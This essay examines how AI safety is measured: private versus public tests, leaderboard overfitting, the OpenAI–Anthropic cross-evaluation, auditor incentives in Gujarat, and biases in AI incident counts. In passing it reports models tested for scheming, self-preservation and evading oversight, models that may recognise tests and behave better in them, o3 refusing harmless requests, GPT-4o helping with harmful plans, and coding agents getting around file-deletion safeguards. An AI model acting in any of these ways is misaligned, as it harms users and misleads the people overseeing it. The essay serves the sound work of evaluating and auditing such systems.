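A developer can tune a model to a safety test more easily when it knows what the test contains. Evaluators can use private tests, whose items developers don't see in advance. Readers of the scores then have to trust whoever runs the test, so it matters who that is, who pays them and whether anyone checks their work.

### What a hidden draw rewards

In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues treat the choice between public and private tests as a game between an evaluator and one developer. The evaluator first announces a scoring rule and a method of choosing tasks. The developer then picks a model, and finally the evaluator chooses the tasks and publishes the score. A task can be a single prompt or a whole data set. The evaluator may not know all the tasks that matter to users, and the developer may know some that the evaluator doesn't.

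Suppose a chatbot can harm its users by giving bad medical advice, helping with fraud or encouraging delusions, and the evaluator knows about only the first two hazards. If the evaluator publishes a fixed test on those two, the developer's score doesn't depend on how the chatbot responds to delusional users. Truong and colleagues prove that when the evaluator doesn't know every relevant task, no fixed published test can guarantee the best model for society. This is a worst-case result. Work on medical advice and fraud might also make the model better with delusional users, but the test gives the developer no reason to check whether it does.

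Suppose the evaluator keeps its list of tasks secret and scores the model on one of them, chosen at random. A developer that wants the highest expected score will weight each hazard by how likely it thinks the hazard is to come up. If it knows about delusions and believes the evaluator might too, it will work on them. The secret test can therefore lead a developer to work on a hazard the evaluator has never heard of, because the developer overestimates what the evaluator knows.

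Truong and colleagues give a limit on how much users can still lose:

loss ≤ 4B · TV(μ, π)

The loss is how much worse the developer's chosen model performs, on average over everything users do, than the best model it could have built. μ is each task's real relevance, or its share of use, and π is the developer's belief about how likely the evaluator is to draw that task. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between μ and π. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. B is the most that the choice of model can change the score on any single task.

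If the three hazards' real shares are 40%, 30% and 30%, and the developer expects 50%, 40% and 10%, the distance is 0.2 and the loss is at most 0.8B. This guarantee is weak because the loss can't exceed B anyway, so the bound is useful only when the distance is below 0.25. A tighter step in the proof would halve the bound and make it useful up to a distance of 0.5.

The argument also depends on the developer being well informed. A developer that has never thought about delusions will neglect them whether the test is public or private. Truong and colleagues believe that leading developers tend to be well informed, and cite OpenAI's investment in benchmarks such as FrontierMath. But FrontierMath measures capability, and developers may know less about how their models can cause harm.

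The researchers illustrated the theory with a simulation based on 48 AI models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a capability test. They modelled the tasks as drawing on eight underlying skills and let the evaluator know only the tasks that involved four of them. The simulated developer stayed well short of the best result for users, no matter how many of these tasks the evaluator published. When the test was instead a random private draw of tasks, a developer that knew about all eight skills and could practise on enough tasks came close to that result. The simulated developer follows the theory's assumptions, so the result can't show how a real one would behave.

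### Leakage and noise

A private test loses some of its effect each time the evaluator uses it, because the developer learns what kind of task to expect. To measure this, Truong and colleagues start with a developer whose belief matches real relevance exactly. They give that belief as much weight as N observations, where N is the number of possible tasks. After the developer has seen m tasks, the distance is at most m/(m + N), and so

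loss ≤ 4B · m / (m + N)

The table applies this to 1,000 possible tasks. For the standard errors, it assumes that a model's scores on different tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points.

| | 10 tasks per round | 50 tasks per round |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks seen after four rounds | 40 | 200 |
| Limit on the loss after four rounds | 0.15B | 0.67B |
| Standard error of each score | 6.3 points | 2.8 points |
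| Round in which the limit first exceeds B | 34th | 7th |

The smaller test leaks much more slowly, but the variance of its scores is about five times as high. If the evaluator drew ten tasks separately for each of two equally safe developers, their scores would differ by about 7 points on average.

Writing new questions for every round stops developers from memorising the answers, but they can still learn the evaluator's habits. Suppose a developer initially expects 30% of tasks to involve delusions. If that were right, there would be only a 3% chance that none of the first ten tasks did. After a few rounds without such a task, the developer will suspect that the evaluator doesn't test for delusions at all.

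How soon the developer acts on this suspicion depends on how firmly it held its first belief. The formula gives that belief the weight of 1,000 observations, so after seeing 200 tasks without delusions, the developer would still expect them in 25% of tasks. With a weight of 50 observations, it would expect them in only 6%. Leakage could therefore be much faster than the table shows.

To restore the incentive, the evaluator has to change what it tests for. Truong and colleagues suggest that the evaluator can find gaps in its test by looking at reports of incidents the test failed to predict, reviewing the test's coverage, and checking whether different subsets of tasks rank models differently. If the evaluator replaces 10% of its mix of tasks in each round to fill such gaps, about 12% of the original bias remains after 20 rounds, plus some error from inaccurate corrections. Developers' old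 observations also go out of date, so an evaluator that corrects its test quickly can reveal more of it.

Truong and colleagues also derive the number of tasks per round, k, that best balances leakage against noise. It minimises

σ²/k + k/(ρN + k)

Here σ is the standard deviation of task scores on a scale from 0 to 1, and ρ is the share of the test that the evaluator corrects each round. With 1,000 possible tasks, a ρ of 10% and a σ of 0.3, the best k is about three. A score based on three tasks has a standard error of 17 points out of 100, which is too large to rank developers. The formula gives equal weight to the variance of the score and a loss in performance. An evaluator that publishes a ranking should give variance much more weight and use a far larger test.

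In the simulation, the worst combination was revealing many tasks and correcting the test slowly, which is how many public benchmarks work. Faster correction may be difficult in practice. According to Truong and colleagues, HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, although researchers elsewhere produced hundreds a year.

### Several developers and one private test

This game has only one developer, so it leaves out what developers can learn from each other. Suppose five developers take a private test, and the evaluator draws ten tasks separately for each of them in every round. After four rounds each has seen 40 tasks, so the limit on the loss is 0.15B. If they pool their tasks, each knows up to 200 and the limit rises to 0.67B. The test then leaks as much as a 50-task test, although each developer's score is still as noisy as one from a 10-task test. Pooling can happen without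 an agreement, because employees change jobs and several developers may use the same data contractor.

The evaluator can prevent this by giving every developer the same ten tasks on the same day. Developers then gain nothing from pooling, and the comparison is fairer because no model gets easier tasks than another. But developers release models at different times. If the evaluator waits for all of them, it will publish stale scores, and if it reuses the tasks, later developers may hear about them from earlier ones.

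When developers compete for rank, a private test can also push a trailing developer towards the narrow specialisation it was meant to discourage. The theory assumes that a developer wants the highest expected score, but one that cares only about first place may prefer to gamble. Suppose the evaluator draws one of two hazards at random and the leading model scores 70 on both. A rival can build a model that scores 65 on both, or one that scores 80 on one hazard and 50 on the other. Both models average 65, but only the second can win, and it does so half the time. If the evaluator instead tests both hazards and averages the results, the second model scores 65 and loses.

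There is little evidence about how real developers respond to secret tests. The providers simulated by Dave and colleagues barely reacted to secrecy, but they followed fixed rules and could not reason about what a secret test might contain.

### How outsiders can check a private test

The main objection to private tests is that outsiders can't check them for errors in the answer key or for items that happen to suit one developer. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adds that a private benchmark gives its owner sole control over access, updates and scoring.

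Truong, Wang and colleagues discuss Scale AI's private leaderboards in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* Scale publishes its general method but not its test items, so other researchers can't repeat the tests or study individual errors. Scale also sells training data to AI developers. Its tests may resemble the data it has sold to some of them, which would give those clients an advantage even if nobody intended it.

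Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's questions, answer key and rules for scoring and combining answers private. They recommend publishing its design, meaning an account of what the test is supposed to measure and evidence that it does so. The owner of the SAT, an American university admissions test, does roughly this. It keeps the questions private but publishes test specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. The equivalent for a safety test would be a study of how well scores predict harm in use, which is much harder to produce because nobody records the harm a model causes the way a university records grades.

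NIST has long tested face recognition software in a similar way. It keeps its test images secret, often even after a test is over, but publishes its protocols, results and analyses of errors. Any company can enter, and NIST has no commercial interest in who does well. Truong and colleagues think people trust results they can't reproduce partly because NIST is independent.

Publishing a test's design can expose a bias even when the questions remain secret. Wohnig and colleagues criticise Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, because its organisers chose five models and kept only questions that all five failed. Suppose two models can each answer half of all possible questions, independently of each other. If an evaluator keeps only the questions that the first model fails, the first scores 0% and the second 50%. A reader who knows how the evaluator chose the questions can discount this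 result.

It is less clear whether an evaluator should publish the formula that combines the results. Truong and colleagues count it as content, since developers can optimise for a known formula. But if a safety index kept its weights secret, readers couldn't tell why one developer ranked above another. Truong and colleagues summarise a compromise from economic research by Ederer, Holden and Meyer. The evaluator announces two sets of weights and says it will choose one at random. A developer that dislikes risk then has a reason to work on everything that either set rewards. The evaluator can publish the chosen weights with the results.

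Wohnig and colleagues propose PeerBench, a way to check the questions themselves. Before a test, its writers publish a hash of the questions and answers, a short code computed from them that changes if anyone alters them. After the test, they reveal a random sample of the items. Outsiders can then confirm that the items match the hash and look for errors, bias or earlier publication. Each round, the organisers also replace a fixed share of the questions and never use the retired ones for scoring again.

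A moderate sample is enough to detect widespread faults. If 25 of 500 items are faulty and the organisers reveal 50 at random, the sample has about a 93% chance of containing at least one faulty item. With only five faulty items, the chance falls to about 41%. A matching hash proves that nobody changed the items after the hash was published, but not that all developers knew equally little about them beforehand.

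Questions can also leak during the test. A developer whose model runs on its own servers receives every question in full and could keep a copy. Evaluators usually rely on contracts that forbid this. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) argues that these contracts may not prevent accidental leaks into training data, and proposes running the model and the test together inside secure hardware. The evaluator writes the test using a mock version of the model's interface and never gets access to the model itself. The developer never sees the questions.

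MLCommons's MedPerf platform is a partial precedent from medical AI. It brings models to hospitals' private data, so the data never leaves the institution. If similar arrangements work for leading AI models, they would remove one of the main reasons developers and evaluators distrust each other, but they would not improve a badly chosen set of questions.

### Limiting what repeated submissions reveal

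Even if developers never see a test's questions, they can learn about the test from their scores. Suppose it has 1,000 yes-or-no questions. A team could submit many sets of random answers, keep those that score above 50% and combine them by majority vote. The combined answers would score clearly above 50% on this test, even though the team knows nothing about the subject. An AI developer could do much the same by submitting many variants of a model and building on the changes that happened to raise the score.

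Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a leaderboard called the Ladder that limits this in machine-learning competitions such as those on Kaggle, where teams submit answers repeatedly and see a score each time. The Ladder shows a team a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by more than a set margin, and it rounds the new score to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score.

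For example, suppose the margin is 1 point and a team's best score so far is 80. If its next three submissions score 80.4, 79 and 80.9, the team sees 80 each time. It can't tell which change helped, so it can't accumulate small gains that come from luck. If the fourth submission scores 81.6, the team sees 82.

Suppose a test has n items and teams make k submissions in total. Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's largest error is then at most proportional to (log k / n)^(1/3). Under Kaggle's method, the error can grow in proportion to √k. Going from 10 submissions to 1,000 could multiply the error by ten under Kaggle's method but raises the Ladder's limit by only about 44%. No method can do better than an error proportional to (log k / n)^(1/2), so there may be some room to improve on the Ladder.

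The tests also included a version of the Ladder that sets the margin automatically. In a simulated attack, Kaggle's scores quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder's stayed nearly accurate. On submissions from a real Kaggle competition, the two methods produced almost the same leaderboard. That competition had seen little overfitting, so the result shows that the Ladder did no harm there but doesn't show that it corrected a problem.

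The guarantee assumes each team has only one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Five developers who shared all their feedback would be like one team with five accounts, so the evaluator would need about five times as many items for the same guarantee. Blum and Hardt also describe a stricter version that keeps one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each team. A submission then has to beat the score at a given place by the margin, whichever account it comes from.

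The Ladder always shows a team's best result, which is a serious drawback for safety scores. If a developer's first model scores 90 and an update scores 70, the leaderboard still shows 90. This makes sense in a competition to find the best submission, but people who use the updated model need to know that it is less safe. An evaluator could use the Ladder for feedback during development and then score each released version on new test items.

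### When rivals test each other

An AI company has the skills to test a rival's model and an incentive to find faults. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and they published the results on August 27. Both companies used the ordinary APIs with some external safety filters relaxed, so the results describe the models rather than products such as ChatGPT.

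*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's side of the exercise. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and ran the same tests on its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison. The tests covered flattery, cooperation with misuse, whistleblowing, self-preservation and the ability to evade oversight. In the largest part, a version of Claude played the user in over 1,000 long conversations with each model, and another copy of Claude scored the conversations, usually without information identifying the model being tested.

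Anthropic found o3 to be about as well aligned as its own models, or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with clearly harmful requests, such as planning terrorist attacks, when their instructions encouraged it. Every model except o3 had some problem with flattery. But o3 refused harmless requests most often, in about 4% of the extreme test scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4. In tests with a different automated auditor, which chose its own lines of attack, o3 showed no advantage over the Claude models. The ranking therefore depended on the method even within one company's tests.

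OpenAI (2025) tested the two Claude models in four areas:

| Area | Main results for the Claude models |
|---|---|
| Obeying the operator's instructions over a user's | Best of all the models when the two conflicted, slightly ahead of o3 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Less robust than o3 and o4-mini |
| Avoiding false statements | Refused up to 70% of questions, but often wrong when they did answer |
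| Scheming | Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates, and Opus 4 did worse with reasoning switched on |

Each company published results in which its rival's models matched or beat its own, which is some evidence that neither used the exercise simply to make itself look good. But neither claimed that the comparison was exact, and two problems would affect any tests that rivals run on each other.

When one company tests another's models, two biases can affect the results. The tester's tools suit its own models, which favours the tester. Anthropic used software that it had built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of all conversations, almost certainly for that reason. Anthropic also left out OpenAI's flagship model, o3-pro, because it didn't work with the software. The tester's prompts can also favour its rival. OpenAI tested how Claude handled conflicting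 instructions with prompts from people who had searched for weaknesses in particular OpenAI models, so the prompts were less likely to expose Claude's weaknesses. Nobody knows whether the two biases cancel out.

Both companies also had to agree to the exercise, so a company that expected to do badly could have declined. Two companies that tested each other regularly would both have reasons to be lenient. The companies chose their own tests and exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings. All the models were already on the market, so a bad result couldn't delay a launch. Bowman and colleagues expect such exercises to remain a small part of their safety testing because of the work involved. They think publishing test materials for others to use will cover more models. OpenAI sees a particular role for independent bodies such as the government AI institutes in the US and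 the UK, which could provide standard testing software.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Most outside auditors have a more obvious conflict of interest than a rival does, because the company they examine chooses and pays them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, that tested what happens when this arrangement changes.

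Since 1996, Gujarat had required its most polluting factories to get a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom they hired and paid themselves. The regulator had to certify auditors every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000. For what they were paid, auditors could hardly have taken all the measurements they reported.

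The study covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning, typically about ten days later.
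- In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To see how honestly auditors reported under the old system, the researchers also had the colleges repeat measurements at some of those factories. There, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, and many of the false readings were only just below it. Such false reports were 23 percentage points less common under the new system, a fall of about 80%.

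Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. Even when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm only with itself, its reports were more truthful under the new system, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Factories in the new system also emitted less pollution six months after the last audits, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest factories had made the largest cuts.

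The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that the bonus for accuracy helped on its own. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, for example, an auditor could take the higher fee and also accept a bribe. If factories could choose their auditors, those known for leniency would still get business, whatever the back-checks found.

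### How AI arrangements compare

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies host embedded third-party evaluators. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to hosting them without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Embedded evaluators could have the access to test models before release, or to see results that a company would otherwise leave out of its reports. But Gujarat's auditors had access to the factories, and many still filed false reports. If an AI company chooses its evaluators, pays them and can dismiss them, they will have the same reason to be lenient as those auditors had. An outside body could instead choose the evaluators and set their fees in advance, and the companies could pay into a common fund.

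Later that month, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", and it has no legal force. Its formal terms are weaker than those of Gujarat's old system, in which a factory that failed to submit an audit could lose its water and electricity. Disclosure laws such as California's SB 53 do have legal force, but requiring companies to publish their own risk assessments does not oblige them to let anyone else repeat those assessments.

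Back-checks may be the easiest of the Gujarat system's four parts to copy. If one evaluator reports that a model behaves safely in 98% of cases, a second can check the result by running 100 fresh cases of the same kind. The chance of five or more failures is about 5% if the report is right, and about 98% if the true figure is 90%. The second evaluator needs the same version of the model and the same level of access as the first.

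A back-check can only confirm what the first test measured. In Gujarat, auditors measured the pollution itself, whereas a safety score is an estimate of how a model will behave outside the test. If a model recognises tests and behaves better in them, both evaluators will get the same misleading result.

Random assignment would also be harder with so few evaluators. The Gujarat study had 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second. Few organisations can test a leading AI model for dangerous abilities, and some of them may already work for the developers. A lottery among three evaluators would still prevent a developer from picking the most lenient one, but a developer that dealt with the same three every year would have many chances to win them over. Governments could add evaluators by funding their own institutes, or by paying universities to do back-checks like those the engineering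 colleges did in Gujarat.

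## What counts of AI incidents measure

A safety test can only predict how a model will behave in use, even when the evaluator is honest. An incident count is based on reported harm, so a developer can't improve it by training a model on test questions. But the count also depends on how much people use a system and how many of its failures become public, and both differ between developers.

### Three public lists

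Three widely used lists of AI incidents are the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies). All three depend heavily on news reports. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the first two work. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compares the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC using data from May 2024.

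| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies entries | Anyone may submit a report | Software collects news articles | Anyone may submit a report |
| Who selects them | Human editors | A language model | Human reviewers |
| What qualifies | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | An event in which AI leads to harm (possible future harms count separately, as hazards) | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation |
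| Size | 1,460 incidents in 2026 | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in 2026 | 905 entries in May 2024 |

AIAAIC's definition is broad enough to include a case in which scientific journals published papers with AI-written introductions. Agarwal and Nene point out that this case doesn't meet the OECD's definition of an incident.

By May 2024, four named contributors had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in the AI Incident Database, and the most active of them had submitted 23%. If one of them stopped submitting, the number of incidents added each year could fall even if AI had become no safer.

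The lists also handle duplicates differently. Editors at the AI Incident Database group all reports about the same event under one incident, and one copy of the database had 6,787 reports on 1,405 incidents. They sometimes put related events under a single title. The OECD's software groups articles only within a four-day window, so a follow-up story months later about a lawsuit can become a second incident. The software also includes articles about general trends.

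Duplicates can greatly distort counts of AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, almost a tenfold increase. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

### The yearly totals and two readings of them

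The AI Incident Database's annual total rose from 149 incidents in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) reports these figures, citing two editions of Stanford's AI Index. The OECD monitor's monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026, well above its six-month average of 326, according to Stanford HAI.

Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the database's totals for past years keep changing. A total published soon after a year ends will miss incidents submitted later, so comparing it with an older total that already includes late submissions would understate the growth.

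Williams and Scurrell read the rising totals as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can assure its safety. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI, use the same database as one of several sources. They conclude that leading AI systems are becoming more reliable per unit of use. Both readings are compatible with the totals, because a count combines three quantities:

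count = exposure × harm rate × reported share

Exposure is the amount of use during which incidents could have happened, measured in units such as sessions or agent-hours. The harm rate is the number of harms per unit of exposure. The reported share is the proportion of harms that end up in the database.

The count of AI incidents rose 55% from 2024 to 2025. If the share of incidents reported stayed the same, the harm rate fell by almost half if exposure tripled, but rose by about 30% if exposure grew by only 20%.

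### Six reporting filters

A reporting filter is a stage at which an incident can drop out before anyone counts it. Mengesha and colleagues list six. Suppose that a hospital's AI system recommends a wrong dose and a patient becomes ill. The case reaches a public database only if it passes every filter:

1. Detection: somebody notices that the dose harmed the patient.
2. Attribution: the staff trace the wrong dose to the AI system and not, say, to a typing error.
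3. Recording: the hospital writes this down and keeps the record.
4. Disclosure: the record reaches someone who reports it, such as a journalist or a lawyer.
5. Capture: a contributor or the database's software finds that report.
6. Scope: the case fits the database's definition of an incident.

Small changes at each filter can greatly change the count because the proportions multiply. If each of the six filters passes 70% of the incidents that reach it, about 12% of incidents pass all six. If each passes 81%, about 28% do. The count would then be 2.4 times as high with no change in harm, which matches the growth in the AI Incident Database's total from 2023 to 2025. Nobody knows the real proportions, so this shows only that better reporting could produce growth of that size.

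Incident counts are most likely to include sudden, dramatic harm to English-speaking consumers, such as a chatbot's shocking answer that goes viral or a fatal self-driving car crash that a regulator investigates. Mengesha and colleagues describe a case that is far less likely to be counted, in which a credit-scoring model penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No single victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone naming the problem.

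Technical failures are also easy to miss. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) looked for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its users or developers don't share, and for related behaviour such as ignoring instructions. News stories seldom cover such cases unless they cause a death or other obvious harm, so the study collected more than 183,000 chatbot and coding transcripts that users had posted on X. It found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, including coding agents that got around safeguards against deleting files.

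The monthly number of these incidents rose 4.9-fold, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject is unlikely to explain the whole increase. But this comparison only partly accounts for changes in the share of incidents that get reported, and it doesn't account for changes in how much people used AI agents. If use of coding agents tripled over the period, the harm rate may not have changed at all.

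### How the safer developer can look worse

Unequal reporting can reverse a comparison between developers. Suppose developers A and B have systems that get the same amount of use. A's systems cause 100 harms, of which a database records 60. B's systems cause 200 harms, of which the database records 40. A's systems cause half as many harms as B's, but A has 50% more recorded incidents.

A causes half as many harms as B but has the higher count, because the share of its harms that gets reported is three times B's. In general, the safer developer has the higher count whenever its advantage in reporting is proportionally larger than its advantage in safety.

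A developer can also raise its own count by becoming more careful. If A improves its monitoring so that 80% of its harms become known, and uses what it learns to reduce the total from 100 to 90, its count rises from 60 to 72. A reader who looks only at the count would think A had become less safe.

Developers' shares of reported incidents can differ even if no developer hides anything. In May 2024, according to Agarwal and Nene, the AI Incident Database listed 39 incidents for systems deployed by Tesla and 20 for OpenAI. Other people can see a car crash, and the police usually record it, whereas bad advice from a chatbot may leave no trace outside the conversation. People are also exposed to the two companies' products in very different ways. Another 23 incidents, more than OpenAI's total, had no known deployer.

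Changes in one developer's count are easier to interpret if the share of its harms that gets reported stays constant. If a database always records 60% of developer A's harms, a 20% fall in the count means a 20% fall in harms. Mengesha and colleagues therefore put more trust in trends than in absolute numbers. But the share changes when a developer improves its monitoring, when journalists lose interest in a familiar kind of failure, or when the developer has new reasons to disclose or withhold incidents.

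### Small numbers

Chance also makes developers' counts hard to compare. Suppose that two developers with equal exposure and equal reported shares have 4 and 9 recorded incidents. If incidents occur independently at a constant average rate, the probability of n incidents follows the Poisson distribution:

P(n) = λⁿ · e^(−λ) / n!

Here λ is the expected number of incidents. A 95% interval gives the values of λ that fit the observed count reasonably well. For a count of 4, it runs from about 1 to 10. If λ were below this range, the chance of seeing 4 or more incidents would be under 2.5%, and if λ were above it, the chance of seeing 4 or fewer would be under 2.5%. For a count of 9, the interval runs from about 4 to 17.

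The two intervals overlap between about 4 and 10. Intervals can overlap slightly even when there is good evidence of a difference, but a direct test doesn't provide good evidence of one here either. If the developers were equally safe, chance would divide 13 incidents at least this unevenly about 27% of the time.

With ten times as many incidents, 40 and 90, the intervals would be about 29 to 54 and 72 to 111 and would not overlap. Precision depends on the number of incidents, so 4 incidents in a billion sessions leave as much relative uncertainty as 4 in a thousand. Even a developer with no recorded incidents could have an expected number as high as 3.7.

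These intervals are too narrow if incidents come in clusters. One faulty update can cause many failures in a week, and a journalist's investigation can uncover a dozen old cases at once.

*The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) reached a similar conclusion about the construction industry. TRIR, the total recordable incident rate, is the number of injuries needing more than first aid per 200,000 worker-hours, roughly what 100 people work in a year. Companies use it to choose contractors and judge managers.

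A study of 15 years of monthly data from ten construction companies found that 96% to 98% of the variation in their incident rates was random. Predicting a company's future rate reasonably well took at least 100 months of data. The study gives the total as 3.26 trillion worker-hours, but that would require more than 100 million full-time workers, so the true figure must be much smaller.

In one example, a company with 7 injuries in 980,000 hours has a rate of 1.4 per 200,000 hours, and another with 24 injuries in 6 million hours has a rate of 0.8. The first rate is almost twice the second, but their 95% intervals overlap, at 0.69 to 2.95 and 0.54 to 1.19. If both companies were equally safe, the first would have 7 or more of the 31 injuries about 13% of the time.

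Hallowell and colleagues conclude that comparing companies by this rate is invalid in nearly every practical case. That is a little too strong as a general rule for counts, because a very large difference can be clear even with few incidents. For example, with equal exposure, counts of 2 and 20 have intervals of about 0.2 to 7 and 12 to 31, which do not overlap.

They also found no association between the injury rate and deaths, and the two seem to have different causes. AI incident lists likewise mix near misses with deaths, and Agarwal and Nene found it hard to judge severity from the information in either list they studied. A falling count of mostly minor incidents is therefore weak evidence that catastrophic failures are becoming less likely.

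### Who holds the exposure data

Dividing the count by exposure corrects for differences in use. The best public example is self-driving cars, because US law requires companies to report certain crashes. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 such reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. They estimate that the cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. The number of reports almost doubled, but the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles.

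The mileage figures come from the industry. An industry association publishes totals about once a year, and Waymo, the largest operator, occasionally announces milestones. To estimate all miles driven by the end of 2025, the researchers had to assume Waymo's share of the total, and their two sources implied 49% and 68%. The rate for 2025 would be about 4.4 with a 49% share and about 7.5 with a 68% share. The rate falls in both cases, but it is uncertain by how much.

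For chatbots, developers hold almost all the useful data. OpenAI has said that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It has also reported how often its models respond badly in difficult conversations of this kind. Mengesha and colleagues applied these figures to all chatbots in the US. They estimated that conversations about suicide or self-harm rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and that those with a bad response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million but fell from 60% to 33% of the total.

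This estimate depends on one company's judgement of its own models. It also assumes that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT. Google, the second-largest provider, had published no comparable user figures by May 2026. After allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, the researchers estimated only a 59% probability that use had risen while harm per conversation had fallen.

Which developer looks safer can depend on the unit of exposure. Suppose developers A and B each have 20 incidents in 10 million sessions. A's chatbot sessions last three minutes on average, while B's agent sessions last an hour. Their rates per session are equal, but A has 40 incidents per million hours of use and B has 2. The choice of unit should depend on what readers want to know, but a developer that picks its own unit will probably pick the one that makes it look safer.

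There may be no usable count of attempts at deliberate misuse, because attackers don't announce their attempts and failed attacks usually go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues could not tell whether deepfake scams or AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies were becoming more harmful per attempt.

### An index of incidents and use

Trout and colleagues tried to build a rate for leading AI systems as a whole, similar to road deaths per mile. The lead author works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and the co-authors include employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who don't necessarily endorse every claim.

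The incident index averages four series: entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and disclosures from OpenAI and from Anthropic, such as numbers of banned accounts. The use index combines user numbers for ChatGPT and Gemini, messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text and other data that models processed, and business spending on access to models, which counts twice. The researchers set each series to 1 in 2023 where data allowed. By 2025, the incident index reached 3.8 and the use index 19.3, so the ratio of incidents to use fell by 80%.

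The ratio still fell by between 69% and 89% whichever single series the researchers left out. It also fell in 35 of the 36 versions that left out two series. The exception measured incidents using only the companies' own disclosures, most of which had no data for 2023.

The researchers list many biases. More public attention to AI leads to more reports, but routine failures may stop being news, and businesses have reasons to keep failures private. Companies that invest more in detection find more violations, and their figures include harms they prevented. The number of lawsuits depends on the legal market as well as on harm. Measures of AI use are also biased, because newer models process far more text for a small gain in quality and Google's figures include AI answers in ordinary searches. There are only three yearly data points.

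Leaving out some series can't reveal a bias that affects all of them. The ratio of reported incidents to exposure equals the harm rate times the reported share, so it would also fall by 80% if the harm rate stayed constant and the reported share dropped to a fifth of its earlier level. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting in the AI Incident Database outweighs the effect of greater attention. If they are right, that series overstates the improvement.

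The improvement is much smaller in the one comparison where both series come from the same company. OpenAI's moderation actions and related reports grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025, while daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the number of actions and reports per message fell by about 12%. Better detection may have hidden a larger improvement. Trout and colleagues call their overall conclusion directional and not definitive. That seems fair for the claim that use has grown faster than reported incidents, but the evidence that harm per use has fallen is weaker.

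### Estimating the incidents that nobody listed

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two lists to estimate how many cases both of them missed. Ecologists use it to count animals, and epidemiologists use it to count cases of disease. Suppose that one list has 60 incidents, another has 50, and 20 incidents appear on both. The second list caught 20 of the first list's 60, or a third. If it caught a third of all incidents, its 50 entries imply a total of

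60 × 50 / 20 = 150

The two lists together contain 90 different incidents, so an estimated 60 are on neither. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the 95% interval for the total is wide, from roughly 110 to 185.

The method could in principle correct the comparison between A and B. A caused 100 harms, and the first list recorded 60 of them. If a second, independent list recorded 50, about 30 would appear on both, and the estimate would be 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. B caused 200 harms. If the two lists recorded 40 and 50 of them, with 10 on both, the estimate would be 40 × 50 / 10 = 200. A, the safer developer, would then have the lower estimate.

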